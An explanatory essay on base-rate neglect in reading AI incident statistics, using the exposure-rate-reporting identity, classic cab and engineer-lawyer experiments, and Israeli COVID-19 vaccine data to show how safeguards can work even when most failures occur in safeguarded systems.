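# Base-rate neglect in reading incident statistics about safeguarded AI systems

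## What does a count of AI incidents measure?

Base-rate neglect is the mistake of judging from particular cases while giving too little weight to how common something is in the population the cases came from. Nearly every widely used chatbot has gone through safety training, the stage of development at which a company teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and to behave acceptably in general. Nearly every chatbot failure that reaches a newspaper will therefore involve a safety-trained model, whether the training prevents nine harms in ten or none. People often neglect this base rate when they argue that safety training does not work because most reported failures involve safety-trained models. Their premise may well be true, but they need other evidence to support the conclusion.

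A related argument starts from a total instead of a share. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, lists as a main takeaway that responsible AI is not keeping pace with AI capability, and supports this partly with a rise in documented incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The takeaway also has other support, chiefly that developers seldom publish results on shared safety tests. But the 55% rise in incidents could come from worse systems, more use of the same systems, or more journalists covering the subject. Distinguishing these explanations requires a few definitions and one line of arithmetic.

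### The terms

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, such as safety training, a filter that blocks certain outputs, monitoring, or an outside audit. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm.

Databases define "incident" differently. Stanford's figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public archive that editors build from submissions and news stories. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how these editors accept allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on every factual claim. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, defines an incident as an event that actually resulted in some harm, directly or indirectly. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the same annual survey, gives the wording.

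Atherton and McGregor count a near harm only when something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot starts moving dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't one. This rule is sensible for an archive of things that went wrong, but it means the archive tends to include the failures of built-in safeguards and omit their successes.

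*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles driven, conversations held or test runs completed. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. The *reporting probability* is the chance that somebody notices a harmful event and it enters the data. The *base rate* is how common something is in the whole population. Here it mostly means the share of all AI use that takes place under a safeguard. Choosing a unit of exposure is hard, but for now a "session", one sitting with a chatbot, will do.

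### The identity

Write X for exposure, r for the harm rate and q for the reporting probability. Then

reports = X × r × q

Multiplying the number of sessions by the rate of harm per session gives the number of harmful events. Multiplying that by the chance that each event gets into the data gives the number of reports, which here means distinct recorded events. The AI Incident Database instead uses "reports" for the source documents attached to an event. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 75 incidents involving driverless cars had 565 such reports between them.

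X depends on adoption and can grow tenfold without any change to the product. People who ask whether a system is safe usually mean the harm rate, r, which most safeguards exist to reduce. The reporting probability, q, depends on victims, journalists, lawyers and regulators, and on how hard a company looks for trouble in its own logs. Some safeguards affect both r and q. A company that starts monitoring for abuse may prevent some harms and discover others it would have missed before, so its count can rise.

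Of the three, q is the easiest to forget and probably the hardest to estimate. It varies with the kind of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident records favor sudden and legally visible events. When a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, there is seldom a single event for a reporter to write about. It also varies with the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases relying on media coverage overrepresent incidents from large, English-speaking firms. So q is an average over events with very different chances of discovery, and it can shift when the mix of harms shifts, even if reporting habits stay the same.

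The share of incidents that get recorded also appears to change over time. California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month, and found a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean that the two series rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they had no linear relation. Allowing for delays in news coverage barely raised the correlation. Some of the mismatch arises because the mandatory reports include minor collisions, such as scraped bumpers, that rarely make the news. Still, someone who had only the news-based series would have learned very little about when collisions were rising.

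The identity holds by definition, provided that each harmful event appears in the data at most once and every entry is a harmful event. So anyone who draws a conclusion about r from a number of reports has assumed something about X and q, whether or not they noticed. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) breaks raw counts into the same three factors, as do Abraham and colleagues. Both groups borrow the approach from epidemiology, where case numbers depend on how many people doctors test.

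### A two-year example

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million sessions in its first year. It causes 10 harms per million sessions, and 2% of harms get reported. In its second year it has 300 million sessions, causes 5 harms per million, and 4% of harms get reported.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions (X) | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Harms per million sessions (r) | 10 | 5 | × 0.5 |
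| Total harms (X × r) | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Share reported (q) | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
| Reports (X × r × q) | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

Reports triple, the harm rate halves, and total harm goes up by half. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A user deciding whether to open the chatbot needs to know the harm rate, because it describes the risk of one session, and that risk has fallen. A health ministry needs to know total harm, because 1,500 people in trouble need more help than 1,000 did. The number of reports measures only how many cases have reached the people who keep the database, which helps them decide how many editors to hire.

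Other histories would have produced the same 60 reports, and the headline "reports triple" would be correct for all of them. If there are 100 million sessions, 2% of harms are reported and the harm rate is 30 per million, the product has become three times as dangerous and total harm is 3,000. If there are the same number of sessions but the harm rate is still 10 per million and 6% of harms are reported, the only change is that people are paying more attention, and total harm is still 1,000.

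Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of harms is a numerator, which nobody can interpret without a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Santoro, a professor of management who advised a project on classifying AI incidents, considers the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance.

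Dividing by exposure doesn't fully solve the problem, because it removes only one of Santoro's four explanations, deployment. Improvements in reporting and detection are both part of q, which the division leaves unchanged. In the two-year example, 20 reports in 100 million sessions and 60 reports in 300 million sessions both come to 0.2 per million. An analyst who divided by exposure but didn't account for changes in reporting would conclude that the product had not improved, even though its harm rate had halved.

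### A case with real numbers

Data good enough to fill in the identity are rare. Mengesha and colleagues come close with an estimate for conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Each such conversation is one unit of exposure, and they count it as a harm if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

They began with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to US users of all chatbots, then applied OpenAI's published results on how often its models respond badly in such conversations. This gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, with 2.4 million bad responses, and 12 million in 2025, with 4 million bad responses. The share of conversations that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about 33%,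 while the number rose by two thirds. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12.

Those entries also show that a record in a real database doesn't always correspond to one event. Both entries for 2024 describe an individual suicide. Of the twelve for 2025, six concern individual cases, three report safety tests that elicited bad responses from chatbots, and three are composite stories about a general pattern. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many harms the twelve entries covered. Its estimate ranged from 10,014 to 110,025, with almost all of the harms coming from two of the composite stories. The count of individual cases alone tripled from 2 to 6, but these numbers are far too small to support much of a conclusion.

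The fall in the harm rate is moderately well supported. It depends on assuming that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and that assumption looks weakest for companion apps popular with teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues put rough uncertainty ranges on their inputs and simulated the outcomes. About 59% of the weight fell on rising use with a falling harm rate, about 10% on a rising harm rate without a fall in use, and the rest on no clear trend.

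### Is harm growing, and does the safeguard help?

People often run together two questions that need different evidence: whether AI harm is growing, and whether a particular safeguard lowers it.

To find out whether harm is growing, and why, an analyst has to track exposure as well as incidents over time. The broadest attempt so far is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI whose lead author works for an AI insurer. It combines several measures of incidents with generative AI (database entries, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about abuse on their services) into one index, and several measures of use into another. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index roughly doubled each year, while the usage index grew by about 350% a year. Incidents relative to use fell by more than 80% over the period, even though the incident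 index nearly quadrupled. Trout and colleagues state that the ratio has no bearing on the absolute level of risk.

How far the fall reflects safer systems again depends on q. Trout and colleagues suspect that news coverage misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would lower the ratio without any gain in safety. For that to explain the whole fall, the chance of an incident being recorded would have had to drop to about a fifth of its 2023 level. In the self-harm estimates, database entries grew faster than bad responses, which suggests the opposite trend, although self-harm is one narrow kind of harm. The company figures also include banned accounts and removed content, so a safeguard that catches more abuse raises the incident count. Trout and colleagues point out that this would make the true fall larger than the measured one. They are probably right that there was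 a fall, but its size is unknown.

Driverless cars have a clearer denominator, miles driven, and show a similar but weaker pattern. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly count of incidents was essentially flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles fell. The decline was small enough that chance could easily explain it.

Incident counts and rates alone do not show whether a given safeguard works. Suppose the company in the two-year example installed a new filter between the first year and the second, and the harm rate fell from 10 per million to 5. To credit the filter, we would need to know what the rate would have been in year two without it. The table doesn't include that rate, and its figures are consistent with at least three possibilities. If the 200 million extra sessions came mostly from people asking for recipes and help with homework, the rate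 might have fallen to 5 anyway, in which case the filter did nothing. If the underlying model had become much more capable, the rate might have reached 20 per million without the filter, or 6,000 harms, in which case the filter prevented 4,500 of them. The rate might also have dropped to 4 without the filter, in which case the filter added 300 harms.

Santoro similarly argues that in medicine, even a perfectly measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision could not show that AI caused them, because showing causation would require a controlled comparison with care given without AI. Showing a safeguard's effect requires comparing the system with a similar one that lacks the safeguard and is used in similar ways.

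The chatbot case includes a rough version of such a comparison. Mengesha and colleagues treat a falling harm rate alongside growing use as a sign that existing safeguards are working. That alone would be weak evidence, but OpenAI had also published results for successive versions of its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these, Mengesha and colleagues put the share of bad responses at about 20% for GPT-5 as first released in August 2025, and at about 8% after an October update. Comparing two versions of one model on the same sort of conversation, two months apart, gives much better evidence about a safeguard than comparing two annual totals. It is still imperfect, because OpenAI did its own testing and the update may have changed other things as well.

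The claim that most reported failures involve safety-trained models doesn't show whether those models fail more often than others. That comparison would require knowing what share of all AI use runs on safety-trained models and how often the rest goes wrong.

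## Why do people overlook base rates, and what helps?

Even if someone published the share of all AI use that runs on safety-trained models, readers might not take it into account. Psychologists have studied how people use base rates since the early 1970s, and they have often found that people read them and then leave them out of their reasoning.

### Engineers, lawyers and cabs

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, ran the first controlled experiments. They told 85 people that a panel of psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people that the panel had interviewed 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the hundred, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful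 45-year-old who spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

Jack sounds like an engineer in either group, but he is more likely to be one where engineers are the majority. The odds should be 5.44 times as high there, since 70/30 divided by 30/70 is 5.44. If the correct estimate for a description is 50% in the group with 30 engineers, it should be about 84% in the group with 70. The actual estimates averaged 50% and 55% across all five descriptions.

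People did understand what the mix meant. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% in one group and 70% in the other. But Kahneman and Tversky wrote one of the five descriptions to give no hint of the man's profession. It said that Dick was 30, married, able and well liked, and the median answer for him was 50% in both groups. Even a description with no useful information made people ignore the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people predict by resemblance. They judge how much Jack is like an engineer, which doesn't depend on how many engineers are in the pile.

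Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because people also neglect base rates in a problem with no personalities in it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) gave Kahneman and Tversky's "cab problem" to people who were mostly applicants to the Hebrew University. In the problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Green. A court finds that the witness identifies either color correctly 80% of the time in such light. Participants had to estimate the probability that the cab was Green.

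Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given that B is true. Then

P(Green | witness says Green) = P(witness says Green | Green) × P(Green) / P(witness says Green)

The top of the fraction is the chance that a cab is Green and the witness calls it Green, which is 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12. The bottom is the total chance that the witness says "Green". It adds to that 0.12 the chance that a cab is Blue and the witness calls it Green, which is 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17, for a total of 0.29. Dividing 0.12 by 0.29 gives 41%, so the cab was probably Blue. The witness is fairly accurate, but there are so many Blue cabs that mistakes about them outnumber correct sightings of Green ones.

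Across three studies with 147 people, the median answer and the most common answer were both 80%. In Bar-Hillel's own sample, only about one person in ten gave an answer near 41%. When she and other researchers changed the order of the facts, the colors, the base rate and the witness's accuracy, the typical answer still followed the witness's accuracy.

Another of Bar-Hillel's problems is closer to an incident statistic. She told 37 people that 80% of young adults are married and 20% are single, and that the percentage of suicides is three times as high among the single. She then asked how many of 100 young adults who died by suicide were single. The answer is 43, because the ratio of single to married is 20/80 × 3, or 3 to 4. The median response was 75, the figure you get by using only the threefold risk.

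If we replace married people with sessions on safeguarded chatbots, and single people with sessions on chatbots without the safeguard, the same numbers describe a safeguard that cuts the harm rate by two thirds. Safeguarded chatbots would still account for 57 of every 100 incidents. Someone who reasons like Bar-Hillel's typical subject would expect 25, and would think on seeing 57 that the safeguard had failed.

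### Why people use some base rates

Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore base rates because they consider them irrelevant. People can combine two uncertain pieces of information. When she gave them two witnesses who disagreed about the cab, nearly everyone gave an estimate between the two testimonies, though they still ignored the number of cabs.

Bar-Hillel then looked for base rates that people would use. In one problem, with the same numbers as the cab problem, a pumping station has two motors, and motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time points to motor B. When 39 people estimated the chance that B was at fault, their median answer was 40%, almost exactly right. A history of breakdowns suggests that a motor is in bad shape, whereas the number of Blue cabs in a city seems to have no bearing on which company's cab was in a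 particular accident. But across seven problems that she designed to make the two pieces of information seem equally relevant, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, so the near-perfect result for the motors may be partly luck.

Tversky and Kahneman (1982), in *Evidential impact of base rates*, call the two sorts of base rate causal and incidental. When they rewrote the cab problem so that the base rate seemed to bear on the cause of the accident, participants gave answers closer to 41%.

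The share of AI use that takes place under a safeguard is an incidental base rate. The popularity of safety-trained chatbots does not cause any of them to give a dangerous answer, so a reader can easily treat the figure as background. The same reader would probably take into account a claim that one company's chatbot fails twice as often as rival chatbots, because that sounds like a fact about the product.

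### Three ways to misread an incident statistic

These experiments measured what people do with a base rate they are given. Readers of incident statistics make two other mistakes that are easy to confuse with base-rate neglect.

One reason people overlook base rates is that they confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. P(safeguarded | incident) is the chance that a system had a safeguard, given that an incident occurred. P(incident | safeguarded) is the chance of an incident, given that the system has a safeguard. The first can be 95% while the second is one in a million. Bar-Hillel mentions that in Rhode Island in 1957, more pedestrians died crossing with the signal than against it. Presumably far more people crossed with it. Anyone who ignored traffic signals because of this evidence would be mistaking the share of deaths that happened with the signal for the risk of crossing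 with it.

People also overlook base rates because of denominator neglect, the tendency to be impressed by a large numerator whatever it is divided by. *Frequency or total number* (Jie, 2022) describes the classic demonstration by Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), who offered people a prize for drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. One bowl held 10 beans, one of them red, and the other held 100, nine of them red. People knew the small bowl gave the better chance but still felt luckier with the large one.

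Most reports of AI incidents give no base rate, so their readers can't ignore a stated one. If a report gives a share ("most failures involved safety-trained models"), readers are likely to mistake it for the chance that a safety-trained model fails. If it gives a total, the likely mistake is denominator neglect. Readers could avoid both mistakes if they noticed that the base rate was missing, but they seldom do. Bar-Hillel describes a 1973 experiment in which the psychologist Hammerton left the base rate out of a problem much like the cab problem, and his subjects showed no sign of noticing.

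Publishing total usage alongside an incident count may not be enough to correct readers' sense of the risk. Jie asked online participants to imagine a business trip to a country of a billion people where COVID-19 was spreading. Some read that 100,000 people there were infected, and others that 1 in every 10,000 were. The risk was identical, but those who read the total rated the trip as more dangerous. Jie told only some of this group the country's population, and their ratings did not differ significantly from the rest of the group's. Jie takes this as evidence that people largely ignored the population. That may be a little strong, since each group had only about 70 people and those who knew the population did rate the risk somewhat lower. Still, a usage figure three paragraphs below a headline incident count probably does little to change how readers judge the risk.

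Jie had more success with a proportion placed beside the total. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the risk at 49 when they saw the total alone, and at 30 to 32 when they also saw the infection rate written as 0.0001. In a parallel experiment, adding "1 in 10,000" beside the total made no difference. The decimal probably didn't improve anyone's understanding. Of the people who saw only the decimal, 72% misjudged how many were infected, and most of them guessed too low. Because tiny decimals are hard to picture, a company could use them to make its failures look negligible.

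### Counting instead of calculating

The cab problem becomes easier if you count cabs. Out of 100 cabs, 15 are Green and 85 are Blue. The witness would correctly call 12 of the Green cabs Green and mistakenly call 17 of the Blue cabs Green. So 12 of the 29 cabs that the witness calls Green are actually Green.

Such numbers, which psychologists call natural frequencies, are whole-number counts from a single population that keep each group at its natural size. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested them on 60 students in Salzburg with 15 problems, including the cab problem. The researchers counted a solution only if the number was exactly right and the student's written working showed a valid method. With probabilities, students solved 16% of the problems in the usual wording and 28% in a shortened one. With natural frequencies, they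 solved 46% and 50%, respectively.

Experts also overlook base rates, and presenting problems as frequencies helps them too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite an earlier survey in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer at 70% to 80%. The correct answer, based on the numbers in the question, was about 8%. In a later study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), 46% of physicians' answers were right when the problems were given as frequencies. Using frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 45% among medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, and from 20% to 39% among managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*.

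The average gain is smaller than these results suggest. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, pooled 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed that the format helps. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, give the figures from the published version of that analysis: 4% of people answer correctly with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three quarters still get the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many of the people who got it wrong had converted the counts back into percentages and then got lost. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that the format mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Pighin et al. (2016) argue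 that one reported success came from a marking scheme that accepted common wrong answers.

Showing frequencies in a diagram can make answers more accurate. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42% of answers were right when people read frequencies as text, and 60% when they saw them in a tree that splits the population into branches. Only 22% were right with a tree of probabilities, so the counts seem to matter more than the drawing. The evidence for other kinds of pictures is more mixed. *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) reports that one earlier experiment found no measurable difference in accuracy between text alone and text with a visualization.

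These were all textbook problems that supplied every number. COVID-19 was a harder test, because news stories kept reporting that many or most infected people were vaccinated. Some people used counts to correct the impression this gave. North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Base Rate Fallacy* describes 100 people, 80 of them vaccinated, with two infections among the vaccinated and two among the unvaccinated. Half the infections are in vaccinated people, but their risk is 2 in 80, a quarter of the unvaccinated group's 2 in 20.

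In *How do we help people understand statistics that matter to them?*, the mathematician Devlin recommends explaining such statistics without numbers. Devlin would ask readers to imagine that everyone had been vaccinated. Every patient in hospital would then be vaccinated, however good the vaccine. Radio journalists used the same thought experiment in KCBX's *Planet Money Investigates The Base Rate Fallacy* (2021) to discuss Iceland, where 71% of the population had been vaccinated and most new cases were among vaccinated people.

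Nobody seems to have tested directly whether such explanations correct how people interpret infections among the vaccinated. The closest studies examined other questions. In *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects*, a randomized trial, some participants scrolled through a million dots, one of them red, to see how rare a side effect was. This addresses denominator neglect but not the other two mistakes. In *Public misperceptions of COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness and waning*, Lunn and Timmons (2022) surveyed 2,000 adults in Ireland, and 57% of those who gave a number underestimated how well the vaccines prevented death. News about infections among the vaccinated may have contributed, but Lunn and Timmons did not investigate the cause.

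### Is it really a fallacy?

Some critics doubt that the neglect is as general as the textbook examples suggest. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) reran the engineer and lawyer experiment and let some people draw the descriptions at random themselves. Those people's answers came closer to Bayes' theorem, perhaps because they now believed the draw was random. Jonathan Koehler reviewed the literature in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996) and concluded that people rarely ignore base rates entirely, and that the weight they give them depends on the task. Even the small gap that Kahneman and Tversky found, between 50% and 55%, was statistically significant.

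Other critics question whether the neglect is irrational. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), argued that people who answer 80% may be reasoning properly about a different question, namely what happened in this one accident. A city-wide count of cabs is not obviously relevant to that question. The objection has some merit, since green cabs might do most of the night driving, which would make 15% the wrong starting figure. Bar-Hillel herself accepted that a figure for the part of town where the accident happened could properly replace the city-wide figure.

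Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call the neglect of base rates "perfectly rational" for someone who learns by counting cases as they come. They imagine a physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a disease. Of those 10, 8 had a symptom, and so did 95 of the others. When a new patient has the symptom, the physician needs only those two counts to work out that the chance of disease is 8 out of 103, or about 8%. She can ignore how common the disease is because her counts already reflect it.

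The fact that most reported failures involve safety-trained models still doesn't show that safety training fails. Cohen's defense applies to judgments of a single case, whereas whether a safeguard works depends on how often harm occurs with it and without it. The physician can forget the base rate only because she has seen healthy people as well as sick ones. An incident database is more like the files of a physician who keeps records only of patients who died. Those files might show that most of the dead had taken a certain medicine, but they could not show whether the medicine helped.

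The critics have a stronger case about which base rate to use. If 95% of all chatbot sessions run on safety-trained models, but people who want help with a crime seek out the models behind the other 5%, then 95% is the wrong base rate for incidents of that kind, and a reader is sensible to hesitate before applying it.

So a writer who has usage data should put the counts for both groups side by side. The writer could say, "Of 10 million sessions, 9 million ran with the filter and 1 million without it. Eighteen of the filtered sessions and six of the unfiltered ones ended in harm." Three quarters of those incidents happened in filtered sessions, yet filtered sessions ended in harm a third as often as unfiltered ones. Most readers won't do the division even then, so the writer should also state that result. If nobody knows the usage figures, the writer can still use Devlin's thought experiment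 and ask readers to imagine that every chatbot had been safety-trained.

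## Can safeguards work if most failures happen in safeguarded systems?

They can, as the COVID-19 vaccines show. On August 15, 2021, the vaccines were preventing most severe cases in Israel, even though 58% of the 515 people in hospital there with severe COVID-19 were fully vaccinated. Anyone with the population figures could have worked out that the vaccines were effective, but some people took figures like the 58% as proof that they had failed. Miller (2021), in *Fact Check*, examines a video from that October titled "Study May Prove This Is a Pandemic of the VACCINATED".

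The calculation also uses *coverage* (c), the share of all exposure that takes place under a safeguard. For a vaccine, this is the share of people who have had it. The *incident share* (s) is the share of incidents that took place under the safeguard, here 58%. *Safeguard effectiveness* (E) is the proportional fall in the harm rate that the safeguard causes, or one minus the ratio of the rate with it to the rate without it. If a filter cuts harms from 10 per million sessions to 2, E is 80%.

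### Israel in August 2021

Jeffrey Morris, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, downloaded the Israeli health ministry's counts for that day and split them at age 50. The economist Gary Smith reports the same counts in Mind Matters' *COVID-19, Bayes' Rule, and Simpson's paradox* (2021). The counts cover people aged 12 and over and exclude those who had received only one dose.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Everyone |
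|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 3,501,118 | 2,133,516 | 5,634,634 |
| Severe cases among them | 11 | 290 | 301 |
| Cases per million vaccinated | 3.1 | 135.9 | 53.4 |
| Unvaccinated people | 1,116,834 | 186,078 | 1,302,912 |
| Severe cases among them | 43 | 171 | 214 |
| Cases per million unvaccinated | 38.5 | 919.0 | 164.2 |
| Coverage (c) | 76% | 92% | 81% |
| Vaccinated share of cases (s) | 20% | 63% | 58% |
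| Effectiveness (E) | 91.8% | 85.2% | 67.5% |

(Miller gives coverage as 73% and 90%, probably because those percentages include people with one dose in the population.)

There were 301 vaccinated patients and 214 unvaccinated ones, but the population had more than four times as many vaccinated people as unvaccinated. The hospitalization rate was 53 per million among the vaccinated and 164 per million among the unvaccinated, so the vaccine seemed to prevent about two thirds of severe cases. That estimate accounts for the base rate but is still misleading, because effectiveness was 67.5% for everyone together, lower than the 92% in the younger group and the 85% in the older one.

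The overall figure compares the average risk in two populations of different ages, so it can lie outside the range of the figures for each age group. Israel had vaccinated nearly all its older people, so those aged 50 and over made up 38% of the vaccinated and 14% of the unvaccinated. Among the unvaccinated, the older group were 24 times as likely to be in hospital as the younger group.

If vaccinated people had fallen severely ill at the same rate as unvaccinated people in their own age group, there would have been about 135 cases among the younger ones and about 1,960 among the older ones, or 372 per million vaccinated people. The rate among the unvaccinated was only 164 per million, so the vaccinated were much more vulnerable to begin with. The vaccine reduced the number of them in hospital from an expected total of roughly 2,100 to 301, a drop of 86%.

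This is an example of *confounding*, a misleading comparison caused by a third factor linked to both having the safeguard and the risk of harm. Here that factor is age. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a pattern that holds in every group shrinks, vanishes or reverses in the combined figures. Smith points out that the pattern in the Israeli figures does not fully reverse. As an example of a full reversal, he mentions a report that Alaska Airlines was more punctual than a competitor at each of five airports but less punctual overall, because so many of its flights went to Seattle, where the weather often causes delays.

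The figures for deaths came closer to a reversal. In a follow-up covering the next few weeks, Morris (2021), in *What do new Israeli data say about effect of vaccines & boosters*, found that 6.9 of every 100,000 vaccinated people without a booster had died of COVID-19, against 8.0 of every 100,000 unvaccinated people. That suggests an effectiveness of about 14%. But 64% of the unvaccinated group were now children under 12, 2.2 million of them, who were too young for the vaccine and almost never died of the disease. When Morris excluded them, effectiveness rose to 69%, and splitting the remaining people at age 60 gave 89% for the younger group and 68% for the older one. An analyst of AI incidents could make the same mistake by counting spell-checkers as AI systems without a safety filter, which would make unfiltered AI look very safe.

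Morris considers these estimates rough. The ministry did not separate people who had already had COVID-19, and they made up roughly a quarter of the unvaccinated. Many of them had some immunity, which makes the vaccine look weaker than it was. In the comments under *Coronavirus and Simpson's paradox*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Morris adds that a count taken on a single day overrepresents patients with long hospital stays.

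### The screening method

Israel published cases and population figures for both the vaccinated and the unvaccinated. Investigators often have much less, perhaps a list of patients with their vaccination status and a rough figure for coverage, but they can still estimate vaccine effectiveness from these.

Take X sessions with chatbots, of which a share c run under a safeguard. Write r₁ for the harm rate with the safeguard and r₀ for the rate without it. The safeguarded sessions cause c × X × r₁ harms, and the others cause (1−c) × X × r₀. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of safeguarded incidents to other incidents, which is s/(1−s). The X cancels, leaving

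s/(1−s) = [c/(1−c)] × [r₁/r₀]

Multiplying both sides by (1−c)/c isolates r₁/r₀. Since E is one minus that ratio,

E = 1 − [s/(1−s)] × [(1−c)/c]

The formula compares the odds that an incident involved the safeguard with the odds that a session did. For Israel as a whole, s was 58.4% and c was 81.2%, so E is 1 − 1.407 × 0.231, or 67.5%, which matches the direct calculation.

A useless safeguard leaves the harm rate unchanged, so r₁ equals r₀, E is zero and s equals c. A quick test is therefore to compare the share of incidents with the share of use. If 81% of people have had a vaccine that does nothing, about 81% of patients will have had it too. Israel's 58% was well below that. A share above coverage would mean that the safeguard does harm or that the two groups differ in some other way, such as age.

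Epidemiologists call this the screening method. *Real-Time Monitoring of the Effectiveness of Six COVID-19 Vaccines* (Horváth, Ferenci and colleagues, 2022) gives the same derivation and dates the method's first use to 1980. *Estimation of vaccine effectiveness using the screening method*, a commentary by Flannery, Andrews and colleagues (2023), covers its later history. Walter Orenstein and colleagues proposed it in 1985 as a tool for health workers investigating measles outbreaks. Farrington's 1993 paper, which has the same title as the commentary, popularized the method and showed how to calculate confidence limits and correct for confounding.

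The method was originally meant as a first check. Chen and Orenstein (1996) explain in *Epidemiologic Methods in Immunization Programs* that a field worker could plot the vaccinated share of cases against vaccination coverage on a chart to see whether the vaccine was performing as expected. A formal study was needed only if the vaccine seemed to be performing worse than that.

Used this way, the method suggests that the alarm about Israel had some basis. Devlin recalls that when the vaccines first came out, the data showed them to be 95% effective against severe illness. With 92% coverage among people aged 50 and over, that effectiveness would produce a vaccinated share of 36%. The actual share was 63%. Earlier infections among the unvaccinated may explain part of the gap, but protection had probably faded too. *Associations of vaccine status with characteristics and outcomes of hospitalized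 severe COVID-19* makes this case, noting that most doses were given more than four months before that wave. A vaccine whose effectiveness falls from 95% to 85% still prevents most severe cases, but it lets through three times as many.

### An AI example

Suppose people hold 100 million sessions with chatbots in a year, 95 million with safety-trained models and 5 million with models without safety training. The safety-trained models cause 2 harms per million sessions and the others cause 10. If every harm gets reported, there will be 190 incidents with safety-trained models and 50 with the others. A newspaper could truthfully report that 79% of failures involved safety-trained models. Yet E is 1 − (190/50) × (5/95), or 80%, so the training prevents four out of five harms in the sessions it covers.

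The next table keeps both harm rates the same and changes only the coverage.

| Coverage | Safeguarded incidents | Other incidents | Total | Incident share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 500 | 600 | 17% |
| 80% | 160 | 200 | 360 | 44% |
| 95% | 190 | 50 | 240 | 79% |
| 99% | 198 | 10 | 208 | 95% |

The safeguard is equally effective in every row. As it covers more sessions, the incident share rises from 17% to 95% and the total number of incidents falls by almost two thirds. Someone who followed only the incident share would think the safeguard was getting worse.

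A low share can be just as misleading. *Comment* (Ellenberg, 2021), a newspaper column by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg on the Israeli figures, compares Israel with Oklahoma, where fewer than 1 in 10 people hospitalized with COVID-19 were vaccinated. The share was low because almost a third of Oklahomans over 65 had not been vaccinated and were filling the hospitals, not because the vaccine worked better there. Ellenberg would still have preferred to be in Israel.

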